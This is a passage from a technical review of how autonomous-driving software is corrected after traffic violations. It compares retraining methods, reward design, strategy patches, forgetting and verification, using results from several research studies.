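A safety driver who takes the wheel provides both a warning and a demonstration. In Gao and colleagues' TakeVLA, a program with complete information about the simulated traffic acts as the safety driver. It takes over when the model fails to slow down within half a second of when it should, when a collision is less than a second away, or when the car is stuck. It then drives for 2.5 seconds, and the model learns from its actions.

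There is no demonstration for the second before the takeover, so TakeVLA attaches a written instruction, such as to stop now to avoid a collision. This works because SimLingo, the model being retrained, briefly describes what it will do before it produces a path. Three rounds of retraining, with about 50,000 examples per round, raised its driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, from 84.8 to 89.7 out of 100. Its success rate rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. In the first round, the takeover examples alone accounted for nearly all of the gain in success rate. The written instructions mainly made the car keep a larger safety margin.

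RoG-DAgger, developed by Zhong and colleagues at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin, adds a check on the expert by testing each proposed correction in a rollout, a short simulation of what would happen next. The check was needed because the expert program, the same one that TakeVLA uses, responds to danger mainly by braking along its planned route. In the last second or so before a collision, that would have worked in only 55% of cases. A wider choice of plans, including steering to one side, raised the figure to 69%.

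Zhong and colleagues also hid from the expert everything outside the model's front camera view, because a model cannot learn to react to a vehicle it cannot see. This made the expert drive slightly worse, but the model learned more from it. Retraining on about 51,000 new examples, mixed 7:3 with old data, raised SimLingo's Bench2Drive score from 85.1 to 90.1 and its score on Longest6, whose routes are about ten times longer, from 22 to 45. Its success rate on unfamiliar scenarios from a third benchmark rose from 55% to 63%. All of these tests ran in one simulator, CARLA, and the rollouts assume that other road users do not react to the car.

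Developers can also search for a recovery instead of relying on an expert driver. Another paper titled *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called R2LPL, whose planner chooses among 4,096 stored paths. After a failure, R2LPL scores the stored paths at each moment of the preceding four seconds for safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the road and the route. If no path is acceptable, it discards that moment as unrecoverable. Otherwise, the best paths become the new training targets.

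The scenarios come from recorded human drives, so R2LPL can also use the human's path. It gives that path 80% of the weight when the simulated car is close to where the human was, and none when the car is far away, because the path would then start in the wrong place. R2LPL also stores up to 4,096 old corrections and repeats them in later training. Without these repeats and other measures against forgetting, the score fell from 79.5 to 76.2 between the fourth and fifth rounds.

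Five rounds of R2LPL raised the planner's score from 60.7 to 83.5 on 272 difficult scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, but Gong and colleagues tested the planner on the same scenarios they used to train it. Training directly on the human drives raised the score only to 60.8, which shows that the planner had not simply memorised those drives. The result is good evidence that a developer can remove known failures this way, but much weaker evidence that the planner would do as well on new roads.

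In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind FixDrive, reason that a failed plan is often mostly right, so replacing all of it would teach the model unnecessary changes. Their system therefore makes the smallest correction it can find. It first uses the simulator's records to identify when the collision happened, what the vehicle collided with, and where that object appeared in the camera image. It then searches a collection of human paths for the one that is safe in the current scene and closest to the failed plan.

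Training on these diagnoses and corrections raised the model's score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 87.7 to 88.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 91.7. Without the correction stage, reinforcement learning still reached 91.2, so it accounted for most of the improvement, although the correction stage reduced collisions further. NAVSIM covers only four seconds of driving at a time, and the other traffic does not react to the vehicle.

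| Method | Source of correct behaviour | Benchmark | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeVLA | An expert program that takes over | Bench2Drive | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| RoG-DAgger | Expert plans checked in short simulations | Bench2Drive | 85.1 | 90.1 |
| R2LPL | Safe paths from a fixed library | nuPlan, difficult scenarios | 60.7 | 83.5 |
| RefineDrive | The nearest safe human path, then reinforcement learning | NAVSIM | 87.7 | 91.7 |

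Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, and the two Bench2Drive results are practically equal. After retraining, both models tested on Bench2Drive still failed more than a quarter of the routes.

### Which weights change, and how

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, which gives training the most freedom. However, it needs a lot of memory and computing time (*A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, 2026), and each new version is a complete new set of weights.

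An adapter is a small set of added weights. In the most common type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, training leaves the original weights frozen and changes only the added ones, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes. If W is a table of original weights, the model uses

W′ = W + B × A

where B and A are two much narrower tables. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million weights. With a width of 16, B and A together have 65,536, or 1.6% as many. A developer who stores the adapter separately can delete it and get the old model back exactly.

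A small adapter can still change behaviour a lot, because its output affects every scene the car meets. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model with a single adapter in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* and found that it forgot about as much as a fully retrained one. They had more success using several adapters for different kinds of scene, such as busy junctions or bad weather, with a small network to choose between them.

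Developers can use reinforcement learning with either full fine-tuning or adapters. The model tries several actions and receives a reward for each, and training makes the better ones more likely, whereas in imitation learning the model copies a correct action. TakeVLA, RefineDrive and several similar systems compare the reward for each attempt with the average for its group of attempts at the same scene. If four attempts receive rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1, so the first attempt becomes more likely and the last less likely.

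Reinforcement learning suits violations that are easier to detect than to correct, because the developer only needs a way to grade driving. But the model learns only from what it tries. If every attempt crosses the stop line on red and earns the same penalty, none scores above the average, so training does not favor any of them. This is one reason to train the model on corrections first.

### Putting traffic rules into the reward

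Developers can also use the result of checking a planned path against a specification as a reward in training. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) does this for a simulated car in traffic, with formulas that trigger rewards or penalties. The size of each reward or penalty influences which behaviour takes priority. *DriveDPO* (2025) combines a path's similarity to human driving with a rule-based safety score into a single training target.

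Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, turned parts of the UK Highway Code into three checks: safe speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. For each scene, the model proposes four actions, and a simple motion model predicts where each would take the car. A rule scores +1 if the car obeys it and −1 if it does not, and rules that do not apply are left out. The reward is

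reward = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules obeyed − (distance from the expert's action)²

The last term keeps the model close to the driving it learned from, but it can also outweigh a rule. Suppose all three rules apply, and the expert drove with the throttle at 0.9 and broke one of them. Copying the expert scores 0.37, while releasing the throttle to obey all three rules scores 1.05 − 0.81 = 0.24, so training would favour the violation.

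RefineDrive's reward prevents this kind of trade for its own safety criteria. An unsafe path receives a reward between 0 and 1, a safe one receives at least 2, and progress adds to the reward only if the path is safe. When Sun, Luo and colleagues used the plain benchmark score as the reward, the car made more progress, but its collision score fell from 98.7 to 98.2 and its time-to-collision score fell from 95.9 to 94.9. With the layered reward, it made the same progress without either loss. A developer fixing a traffic violation could put the broken law in the top layer.

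Dagda and colleagues still got large improvements from their simpler reward. The model passed 97.6% of rule checks, up from 92.9%. On icy roads, its compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%, even though the expert had sometimes broken that rule. Following distance hardly improved, probably because it depends on what the car in front does next.

The most striking result was that compliance with the rule on giving way rose from 0% to 100%. But the check counts a car as giving way once it begins to slow down, so the result does not show that the car would let the pedestrian cross. The test also used recorded images, and the model never drove the simulated car. The same vision-language model described the scenes for both training and testing, so if it missed a pedestrian, the rule check would miss the resulting violation too.

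### Absorbing a strategy patch

When the reward includes driving rules, a strategy patch can serve as a temporary fix until the model is retrained to behave the same way. For example, a patch might limit cars to 30 km/h at junctions when an obstacle is near. The patch protects the fleet while engineers add the same limit to the reward, or use recordings of patched cars as demonstrations, and train a new model. They then test the new model with the patch switched off. If it keeps to the limit, they can remove the patch or leave it in place as a backup.

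Engineers also have to collect the model's failures in simulation with the patch switched off, because on the road the patch prevents the mistakes the model should learn to correct. Zhong and colleagues ran two separate rounds of data collection for a similar reason, since early takeovers suppressed the failures they also wanted to record.

TakeVLA is a partial example. SimLingo relies on a hand-written rule called "creep", which pushes the car forward after it has stood still for a long time. This gets the car moving again but can be dangerous if the car was waiting for a good reason. Gao and colleagues trained SimLingo on cases where an expert took over from a stuck car, then tested it without the rule. It scored 86.4, compared with 79.2 for the original model, also without the rule, and fewer of its routes ran out of time.

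The retrained model had not fully absorbed the rule, though. It still lost 3.3 points when the rule was removed, compared with 5.6 for the original model.

Retraining a model to absorb a patch is useful when a fleet has many patches, since each new rule may conflict with older ones. The model may also learn to slow down in similar situations that the patch did not name. But the developer loses a fix that was easy to read and undo. The original specification therefore remains useful as a test for every later version of the model.

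### Faults that retraining can and cannot correct

Retraining is the natural remedy when the software does not recognise something, such as a school bus's flashing lights in rain, low sun or darkness. Waymo said it had met with Austin's school district for a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and was reviewing what it had learned, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Such data seems suited to retraining perception, although Waymo did not say in the statement that it had used it for this.

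Wrong forecasts of what other drivers will do are also good candidates for retraining. A strategy patch that allows for more forecasting error makes the car more hesitant at every similar junction. A retrained predictor could instead distinguish drivers who will wait from those who will not, at least when there are visible signs such as braking. Training examples are fairly easy to obtain because the log already records what the other driver did next.

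Retraining cannot supply information that the sensors do not provide. Zhong and colleagues point out that SimLingo has no rear camera, so it cannot reliably detect an emergency vehicle coming up behind it. This may partly explain why TakeVLA's success on Bench2Drive's give-way routes stayed at 50% while most of its other abilities improved.

A developer also cannot promise that retraining will change only the intended behaviour. The same weights help produce the car's response to a school bus, a cyclist and an empty road, so a change that improves one response can alter the others. After R2LPL's first round, the planner's collision score rose by 15.8 points, but its progress score fell by 20.1 because the planner had become too cautious. Later rounds recovered most of that loss. Between the third and fifth rounds, the overall score rose from 80.7 to 83.5 while the collision score fell from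 94.9 to 93.2, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the decline in the collision score.

Dagda and colleagues also saw a side effect. On straight roads, their most compliant model braked in 38.7% of its decisions, compared with about 30% for two models trained by slightly different methods. The rules presumably required some of that braking, but a model that brakes more than necessary could annoy passengers or surprise the driver behind.

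### Time and cost

Fleet operators disclose little about how long retraining takes or what it costs. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, Waymo claimed "material improvement" since its software update but gave neither figure. Waymo began installing its June remedy for freeway construction zones about eight weeks after its safety committee started reviewing the first incidents. If that remedy included new weights, Waymo probably collected the data, trained the model and validated it within those eight weeks.

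The research systems were trained on modest hardware. Gao and colleagues used eight Nvidia H20 processors but did not report training hours or a price, and Dagda and colleagues used a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. But these are small models that learn from simulated failures, which cost almost nothing to collect. A fleet operator would also have to find rare events in its logs, obtain correct behaviour for them and test the new model on everything the old one could do.

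## New violations caused by a fix

A fix for one violation can cause a *new failure*, or negative flip, which is a scenario that the system passed before the fix and fails after it. Both strategy patches and retraining can do this. A patch changes the car's behaviour only while the patch is active, so engineers know roughly where to look for harm, whereas retraining can alter the response to any scene. A change can also disrupt software that engineers did not modify, as when Waymo's new predictions around school buses triggered an older feature for clearing the way.

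### When a patch applies too widely

Some patches do harm because they also apply in situations other than the one where the violation occurred. For example, FixDrive's 10-metre rule for the turning collision also applies in almost every city queue, where it makes the car stop 10 metres behind obstacles.

A larger gap protects the car but lengthens the queue. Ten cars, each five metres long, fill about 80 metres of a lane if they stop three metres apart, and 150 metres if they stop ten metres apart. If the previous junction is 100 metres back, the longer queue blocks it. The drivers stuck in the junction would be breaking the law, but the logs of the patched cars at the front would show no violation.

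A patch can also stay active for too long. Sun and colleagues describe the 10-metre rule as applying when a vehicle is close, but they give it no exit event. Under Wang and colleagues' formal definition of μDrive, an active rule ends only with an exit event or a direct command from the driver. Read literally, this would keep the longer gaps in force for the rest of the journey after a single vehicle came close.

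### Two rules for the same setting

Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and a pair can conflict whenever both rules apply at once. When two rules conflict in μDrive, the one already active takes precedence. Wang and colleagues kept the scheme simple so that people could predict what their rules would do, but it has some awkward effects.

μDrive rejects the whole of the later rule, not just the part that conflicts. If a fog rule lowers the top speed and lengthens the following distance, and only the speed conflicts with an active rule, the car gets neither change. The fog rule may also miss its only chance to start. Suppose its trigger is the moment when fog begins, and a rule for narrow streets controls the speed at that moment. When the car leaves the narrow street, the fog rule stays off, because the fog does not begin again.

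The check also misses conflicts between different settings. One rule might set a minimum speed of 40 km/h to keep up with fast traffic, while another sets a maximum of 30 km/h near roadworks. Both rules could be active at once, and no speed would satisfy them.

A developer could instead rank the rules, so that the more important one applies regardless of which started first. Suppose a fleet has two patches that set the gap to the vehicle in front. A rain rule sets it to 10 metres on wet roads. A junction rule sets it to 3 metres just after a junction, so that the back of the car does not block the pedestrian crossing.

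It is raining, and a car five metres long drives through a junction towards a queue. There are 12 metres between the far edge of the crossing and the last vehicle in the queue. With a 10-metre gap the car needs 15 metres, so its last three metres stay on the crossing. With a 3-metre gap it needs only eight and clears the crossing easily. In μDrive the rain rule would win because it was active first. With a priority order, the developer decides:

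| Priority order | What the car does | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Rain rule above junction rule | Stops with its last three metres on the crossing | Pedestrians, who have to walk around it |
| Junction rule above rain rule | Stops clear of the crossing, 3 metres behind the queue | People in the car and in the vehicle ahead, who have less margin on a wet road |
| A new rule above both: enter the junction only if 15 metres are free beyond the crossing | Waits before the junction | Drivers behind, who may miss the green light |

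The danger to the people in the two vehicles depends on speed. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes as hard as the vehicle ahead, it needs a gap of 1.4 metres at 10 km/h but 5.6 metres at 40 km/h. The developer could therefore prioritise the junction rule at walking pace and the rain rule at higher speeds.

Always choosing the more cautious value would not settle this case, because the larger gap protects the people in the car and the smaller one protects pedestrians. A written priority order at least lets others see the choice and object to it.

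### Unfamiliar situations for learned components

A patch doesn't change the trained weights, but it can change the situations the learned components must handle. Suppose a predictor was trained on recordings of cars that approached junctions at about 40 km/h, and a patch lowers the approach speed to 15 km/h. Drivers behind may start to overtake just before the junction, and oncoming drivers may decide they have time to turn first. The recordings contain few examples of either, so the predictor may forecast both badly. Perception can also get worse, because stopping ten metres further back changes the viewing angle to the traffic light and may put a lorry in the way.

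The same problem arises when a run-time rule returns control to a trained model in a position that the model would not have reached on its own. ROSE-Drive's short trial before a full handover is one safeguard. The tests of μDrive and FixDrive measured how the whole car drove, not whether its forecasts became less accurate, so it is unclear how often patches cause this problem.

### Why retraining on one situation alters others

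A very small model is enough to show how retraining spreads. Suppose it decides whether to stop by adding up two signs of danger:

stopping score = w₁ × (large vehicle standing ahead) + w₂ × (flashing red lights)

Each of the two signs starts with a weight of 0.2. The score is the sum of the weights of the signs present, and the car stops if it reaches 0.5. A school bus with flashing lights scores 0.4, so the car wrongly drives past it. A lorry parked at the kerb scores 0.2, so the car correctly drives around it.

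Engineers now train the model on the school bus until its score is 1.0. The bus has both signs, so training raises both weights equally, to 0.5. The car stops for the bus, but the parked lorry now scores 0.5, and the car gets stuck behind it. Although the training data contained no lorries, the lorry's score changed because it depends on one of the weights that training raised for the bus.

Adding old examples to the training data prevents this. If the data also include the lorry with its old score of 0.2, the only weights that fit both examples are w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8. Freezing the original weights does not help by itself, because an adapter that adds 0.3 to each frozen weight has the same effect on the lorry's score as changing the weights directly.

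Real driving models have millions of weights, and nobody can list in advance which scenes depend on the same weights. *Forgetting* is the loss of previously learned behaviour through retraining.

### ContinualDrive: 24 updates and no measurable improvement

Before releasing an update, a developer needs to know whether the new model drives better than the one in service and which scenarios it newly fails. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to answer these two questions. They tested two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which take a description of the surrounding objects and return a path. They trained the starting version of PlanTF themselves and used the published weights of Diffusion Planner.

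They then retrained both planners on recorded human driving from nuPlan, one group of scenarios after another. The seven groups contained 413,939 examples in total. Each group was named after a type of scenario, such as following a vehicle, waiting for a pedestrian or standing in traffic, but in five of the groups fewer than 5% of the training examples were of the named type.

Li and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, adapters alone, adapters with replay, and adapters with gradient projection. Replay mixes in 512 stored examples from each group the planner has already learned. Gradient projection is meant to remove the part of each weight change that would affect earlier groups. The researchers ran each method on both planners three times, twice in the same order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for a total of 24 core runs.

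Each final model drove 56 closed-loop scenarios of 20 seconds, eight from each group. To pass, it had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make at least a fifth of the expected progress. Each model also received a driving score. The deployed PlanTF passed 32 of the 56 scenarios and the deployed Diffusion Planner passed 48. The table gives the results of the main run, in which other vehicles repeated their recorded movements:

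| Planner and method | Score before | Score after | Scenarios lost | Scenarios gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, full fine-tuning | 0.528 | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 0.528 | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters with replay | 0.528 | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| PlanTF, adapters with projection | 0.528 | 0.406 | 9 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning | 0.823 | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 0.823 | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
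| Diffusion Planner, adapters with replay | 0.823 | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters with projection | 0.823 | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

None of the 24 runs measurably improved on the deployed planner in closed loop. Replay and projection protected Diffusion Planner almost completely in the main run, but its small gains were well within the margin of error. With 56 scenarios, the test could not reliably detect score changes smaller than about 0.14 to 0.17, so it might have missed a modest improvement. Li and colleagues therefore tested the eight models in the table on 630 scenarios. All eight scored below the deployed version, including Diffusion Planner with replay (0.820, compared with 0.851).

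Many new failures can appear even when the average pass rate stays the same. In the 12 PlanTF runs, Li and colleagues compared two sets of results on each earlier group, one from just after the planner had learned that group and one from the end. Of 576 comparisons, 116 went from pass to fail and 117 from fail to pass, so two-fifths of the results changed while the overall pass rate barely moved. Some of these changes were due to chance, since pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

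Most of Diffusion Planner's losses with adapters alone came from one group, named after standing in traffic. Training on it increased the average error of the planned paths in the other six groups by about 8 to 10 metres, whether the group came first, fourth or last in training. The cause is unclear. The model may have learned to stand still, but only 4% of the group's training examples showed standing in traffic.

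Training on the next group largely undid the damage, so the final result depended on the order of the groups. The adapter-only model ended at 0.318 when this group came last and at 0.776 when it came first. Replay prevented nearly all of the damage when the group came last, but none of it when the group came first, because there were no stored examples yet. Adapters alone did not prevent the damage, as in the example of the parked lorry. In the core runs, training on this group did 1.75 to 2 times as much damage to the other groups with adapters as with full fine-tuning.

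### Why open-loop scores misled

A developer that relied on open-loop tests would have approved several harmful updates. In six of the 12 PlanTF runs, the planned paths moved closer to the recorded human paths, but the closed-loop score fell in all 12. In the main run with replay, the average open-loop error fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, but the planner failed nine scenarios it had previously passed and passed five it had previously failed.

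Training on human drives brings a planner's paths closer to human ones, which improves its score in an open-loop test. But that score is an average error, which counts a half-metre deviation towards an empty lane the same as one towards a parked car. Small errors also build up in closed loop, and the car may reach a position that appears in no recorded drive and plan even worse from there.

Open-loop error was still useful for detecting a collapse in performance, but not for confirming an improvement. In the Diffusion Planner run that lost 28 scenarios, it rose from 3.0 to 11.2 metres.

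### How far ContinualDrive applies to real fixes

The experiment made forgetting more likely because updates came one group at a time and no method kept any data from the planners' original training. A developer that still has its old data would probably mix some of it into the updates.

Li and colleagues also trained the planners on all seven groups together, which recovered much of the loss. PlanTF with full fine-tuning scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 when updated one group at a time, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822, compared with 0.318. Neither beat its deployed version, so updating one group at a time explains much of the harm but not why retraining failed to improve the planners.

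The choice of data may explain the rest, because the planners learned from ordinary human drives rather than from corrections of their own failures. In the R2LPL experiments, corrected failures helped the planner far more than human drives did. ContinualDrive is therefore good evidence that a routine update can make a planner worse, but weaker evidence about retraining that targets known failures.

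### Forgetting when retraining targets hard cases

Targeted retraining can cause forgetting too. In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve an end-to-end model on the hardest 1% of its training cases. Their system, R2SE, stores the changes in several adapters. If the adapters disagree too much about a scene, the car uses the original model.

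R2SE was compared with three other approaches on the NAVSIM benchmark: full fine-tuning; elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks; and a dynamic network, which adds separate weights for the new cases. Forgetting was measured as the share of test cases whose score fell after retraining.

Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning caused a lot of forgetting, which R2SE reduced by 41%. Weight consolidation preserved old behaviour well but left more hard cases unsolved than any other method. The dynamic network improved the hard cases most but caused more forgetting on the others. R2SE had the best overall score, 91.6, compared with 88.6 for weight consolidation, about 89 for the dynamic network and 87.0 for the original model. In a separate comparison, repeated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning lowered the score by 3.1 to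 7.3 points.

R2SE still made some driving worse. On Bench2Drive, it raised a model's overall success rate from 67.3% to 69.5% and its success at emergency braking from 83% to 90%, but its success at merging fell from 59% to 53%. Liu and colleagues also applied R2SE to VAD, an older end-to-end model, in difficult scenarios with aggressive drivers or accidents. The car completed 85% of the route on average instead of 58%, but its infraction score, where 1 means no infractions, fell from 0.77 to 0.48. Some of that decline may be because a car that gets further has more chances to break a rule, but it is still a serious side effect for someone trying to fix a traffic violation.

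### Too much training, and penalties with side effects

Too much retraining can also leave a model worse than it was before. In *MindDrive*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained a driving model by letting it drive in the CARLA simulator, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a serious error, such as a collision or running a red light. Two passes over the collected drives raised its success rate on Bench2Drive from 49.30% to 55.09%, but further passes lowered it to 45.12%. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to forgetting, because the model adapted too closely to its recent drives.

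Fu and colleagues limited forgetting with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's choices. Without this penalty, the success rate was only 46.73% after just two training passes. A developer with the right data and reward could therefore still do harm by training for too long. Fu and colleagues found the best number of passes by testing on the benchmark itself, so the 55.09% may be slightly too high.

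Penalties for one violation also affected other skills. When Fu and colleagues added a penalty for running red lights to the one for collisions, success at emergency braking rose from 60% to 69%, but success at overtaking fell from 71% to 58%. The percentages are consistent with 45 overtaking routes, which would mean successes fell from 32 to 26, so chance may explain part of the drop. Success at overtaking rose to 76% after they added penalties for leaving the route and ignoring stop signs.

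### Forgetting what objects look like

A model can also lose the ability to recognise things. Many newer driving models start as general vision-language models, which have learned from a wide range of images and text, and developers then fine-tune them on driving data. Mao and colleagues tested what this removes, using 1,000 images of rare road scenes with objects such as geese, a ship or a police officer. They calculated

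knowledge retention = share of important objects recognised after fine-tuning / share recognised before

For one model with three billion parameters, retention was 64.3% after full fine-tuning and 64.6% with a single adapter. A system that combined several adapters with learned prompts retained 79.0%. Full fine-tuning did raise the model's score on questions about traffic from 28.7 to 35.4 points, so a developer that tested only those answers would have seen only the improvement.

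Nine published driving models retained between 30% and 74%. Models trained on more varied data generally kept more, although the comparison is imperfect because the models started from different general models. RecogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that its original model had recognised, and planned unsafe paths as a result.

These figures come from written answers, which another language model graded, and the answers may not match how the car drives. It might brake for a rock it fails to mention, or hit one it has mentioned. The study also covers the first conversion of a general model into a driving model, which is a much larger change than a fix for one violation. Still, it suggests that a fleet could lose its response to rare objects without any change in its results on common ones.

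### Comparing the two kinds of fix

μDrive, FixDrive and these four retraining studies do not compare a strategy patch with retraining on the same failures and driving stack. FixDrive's tests included trajectory correction but no retraining, and the retraining studies mostly compared forms of retraining with one another.

The results from FixDrive and ContinualDrive are not directly comparable. With FixDrive's patches, Apollo still finished all 244 of the official journeys it had finished before, whereas PlanTF lost 19 of its 32 passes on ContinualDrive's test after full fine-tuning. Finishing a journey is a different standard from passing that test. The patches also addressed eight specific violations, while PlanTF learned from seven broad groups of ordinary driving.

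Other examples could suggest that retraining causes new violations less often than run-time changes do. After retraining with replay, Diffusion Planner failed only one of the 48 cases it had previously passed, while ADReFT, which corrects decisions during the drive, caused violations in 11 of Roach's 200 successful cases.

The results establish that retraining can cause new failures, and that replay and limits on how far a model may change can reduce them. The evidence that patches cause harm comes mainly from how the rules work, because nobody has checked a large set of patched drives against the full traffic law. The results cannot show which kind of fix causes fewer new failures for each violation it corrects. To find out, researchers would need a driving stack with both an adjustable planner and learned components, and a set of failures that either kind of fix could correct. They could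 then apply each fix separately, run both versions through the same closed-loop scenarios, and count the scenarios that each version newly fails and newly passes.

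## How much testing and proof each fix needs

Either kind of fix can cause new violations, so a developer has to check it before release. But repeating every test after a one-line rule change takes time, during which the fleet either keeps the old fault or stays off the road. Engineers therefore begin with a *change-impact analysis*, in which they list what the change could affect and then decide which tests and safety arguments to redo.

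### Working out what a change can affect

Under IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems, engineers must determine which software modules a change affects and which earlier safety work to repeat. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, interviewed 14 engineers at a maker of industrial control systems, where developers fill in a 12-question form before they commit a change. The engineers averaged about one analysis a week. They seldom had trouble finding the affected source code, but they found it harder to choose which tests to rerun, especially those that a change affects only indirectly.

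Indirect effects also matter in a driving stack. An analysis of only the prediction software before Waymo's August 2025 release would have missed the school-bus violations that followed.

Many developers also keep a *safety case*, a structured argument that links each safety goal to the evidence for it. Developers have traditionally traced a change through this argument by hand, according to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014). *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm, GSN-IA, that automates part of this tracing. It follows links from the changed parts of the system to the safety case and marks each element there as one to revise, recheck or reuse, but it can only follow links that somebody has recorded.

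Suppose a car turns across oncoming traffic because its prediction model wrongly expects the other cars to wait. The developer could write a patch that increases the yielding distance during such turns, or retrain the prediction model. The two analyses would look quite different:

| | Strategy patch | Retrained prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Yielding distance in turns with an oncoming vehicle | Forecasts for every road user in every scene |
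| Indirect effects | Drivers behind a car that waits longer; other patches that set the same distance | The planner, and every patch or trajectory check that uses forecasts |
| Tests to repeat | Drives in which the trigger occurs, and a sample of the rest | Forecast tests for each type of road user, then the whole closed-loop suite |
| Safety arguments to recheck | Turning, blocked junctions and rear-end collisions | Every argument that relies on accurate forecasts |
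| Evidence to reuse | Tests of perception and brakes, and most drives without the trigger | Separate tests of perception, steering and brakes |

The patched car should drive exactly like the unpatched one until the patch's trigger first occurs, so the patch would not have changed any recorded drive in which the trigger never occurs. Out of 10,000 simulated drives, the engineers might have to repeat only the 300 with a turn that triggers it. The extra software could still disturb the timing of other modules, which is a reason to repeat some of the other 9,700 as well.

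Engineers can't take such a shortcut with the retrained model, because its new weights change nearly every forecast, even if only by a few centimetres. They could start with the drives where the old and new forecasts differ most, but a small difference can also matter if it makes the planner go instead of wait.

### Proofs about a strategy patch

A patch is short enough for a computer to check some of its properties completely. A parser can check that the syntax is valid. A second program can check that every setting stays within an approved range and reject forbidden commands, such as the μDrive command that switches off compliance with traffic signs.

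Finding contradictions between rules requires a solver like the one Lin and colleagues used for trajectory repair. In the earlier example, one rule sets a minimum speed in fast traffic and another sets a lower maximum near roadworks. The solver would look for a situation in which both rules are active and no speed satisfies both. It would find fast traffic beside roadworks, and an engineer could then add a condition to the first rule. If the solver proves that no such situation exists, the proof covers every situation the rule language can describe, which no set of test drives could do. μDrive does not include this check, so a developer would have to add it.

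These proofs cover only the rule and don't establish that the car will yield, so the developer also has to test the car. It will yield only if the perception software detects the oncoming car, the planner finds a path that respects the longer distance, and the brakes slow the car as planned. The prediction model still affects the outcome, even though the patch is meant to compensate for its errors.

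### How far proofs about neural networks reach

Formal verification of a neural network starts from a range of inputs and calculates a range that must contain the output. The two-weight model from the previous section is small enough to verify by hand. After retraining with old examples, its stopping score was 0.2 times the perception software's confidence that a large vehicle is standing ahead, plus 0.8 times its confidence that red lights are flashing. If both confidences are between 0.9 and 1, the score must be too. The stopping threshold is 0.5, so the model stops for every input in the range, including those nobody tested.

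In a network with many layers, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one, and the excess tends to grow from layer to layer. A verifier can then fail to prove a true property. The usual remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges and check each one, which takes time.

An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool gave an answer for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and now included traffic-sign recognition and a simplified object detector.

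The problems in the 2026 competition were narrow, even though the largest network had 138 million parameters, which sounds close to the scale of a driving model. For that network, the task was to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one image could alter its label, and in some cases only a single pixel could change. The traffic-sign problems covered three images for each of three networks. Proving that a network still recognises one photograph of a stop sign after slight changes in brightness is far from proving that a car stops at stop signs.

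The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth and one from the winner. They want future tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) come closest to a complete driving task in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained four networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, to steer a simulated car from one camera at a constant 20 mph. For points along each route, they blended a clear image with one of the same view in fog, at night or in low sun, to cover every intermediate strength of the disturbance. They then calculated how far the disturbance could shift the steering, averaged over the route, and compared this with the shift that would take the car out of its lane.

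On a highway, all six informative results agreed with simulated drives. On an urban road, four of six agreed. In the other two, the method did not certify a model that drove well in fog and at night. That may have been correct, because the calculation allowed the fog's strength to vary from point to point, whereas each drive used a constant strength.

For a model trained only on clear images, fog and low sun shifted the steering more at intermediate strengths than at full strength. In fog, the shift was 69% of the limit at full strength but 101% of the limit at 41% strength. In low sun, it was 37% of the limit at full strength but 187% at 60% strength. A check at full strength alone would have certified the model for both conditions. However, in simulation the car also left its lane at full strength, where the calculated shift was within the limit. The calculation therefore doesn't fully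 account for how steering errors build up during a drive, and its certificates are weaker evidence than the agreement on the highway suggests.

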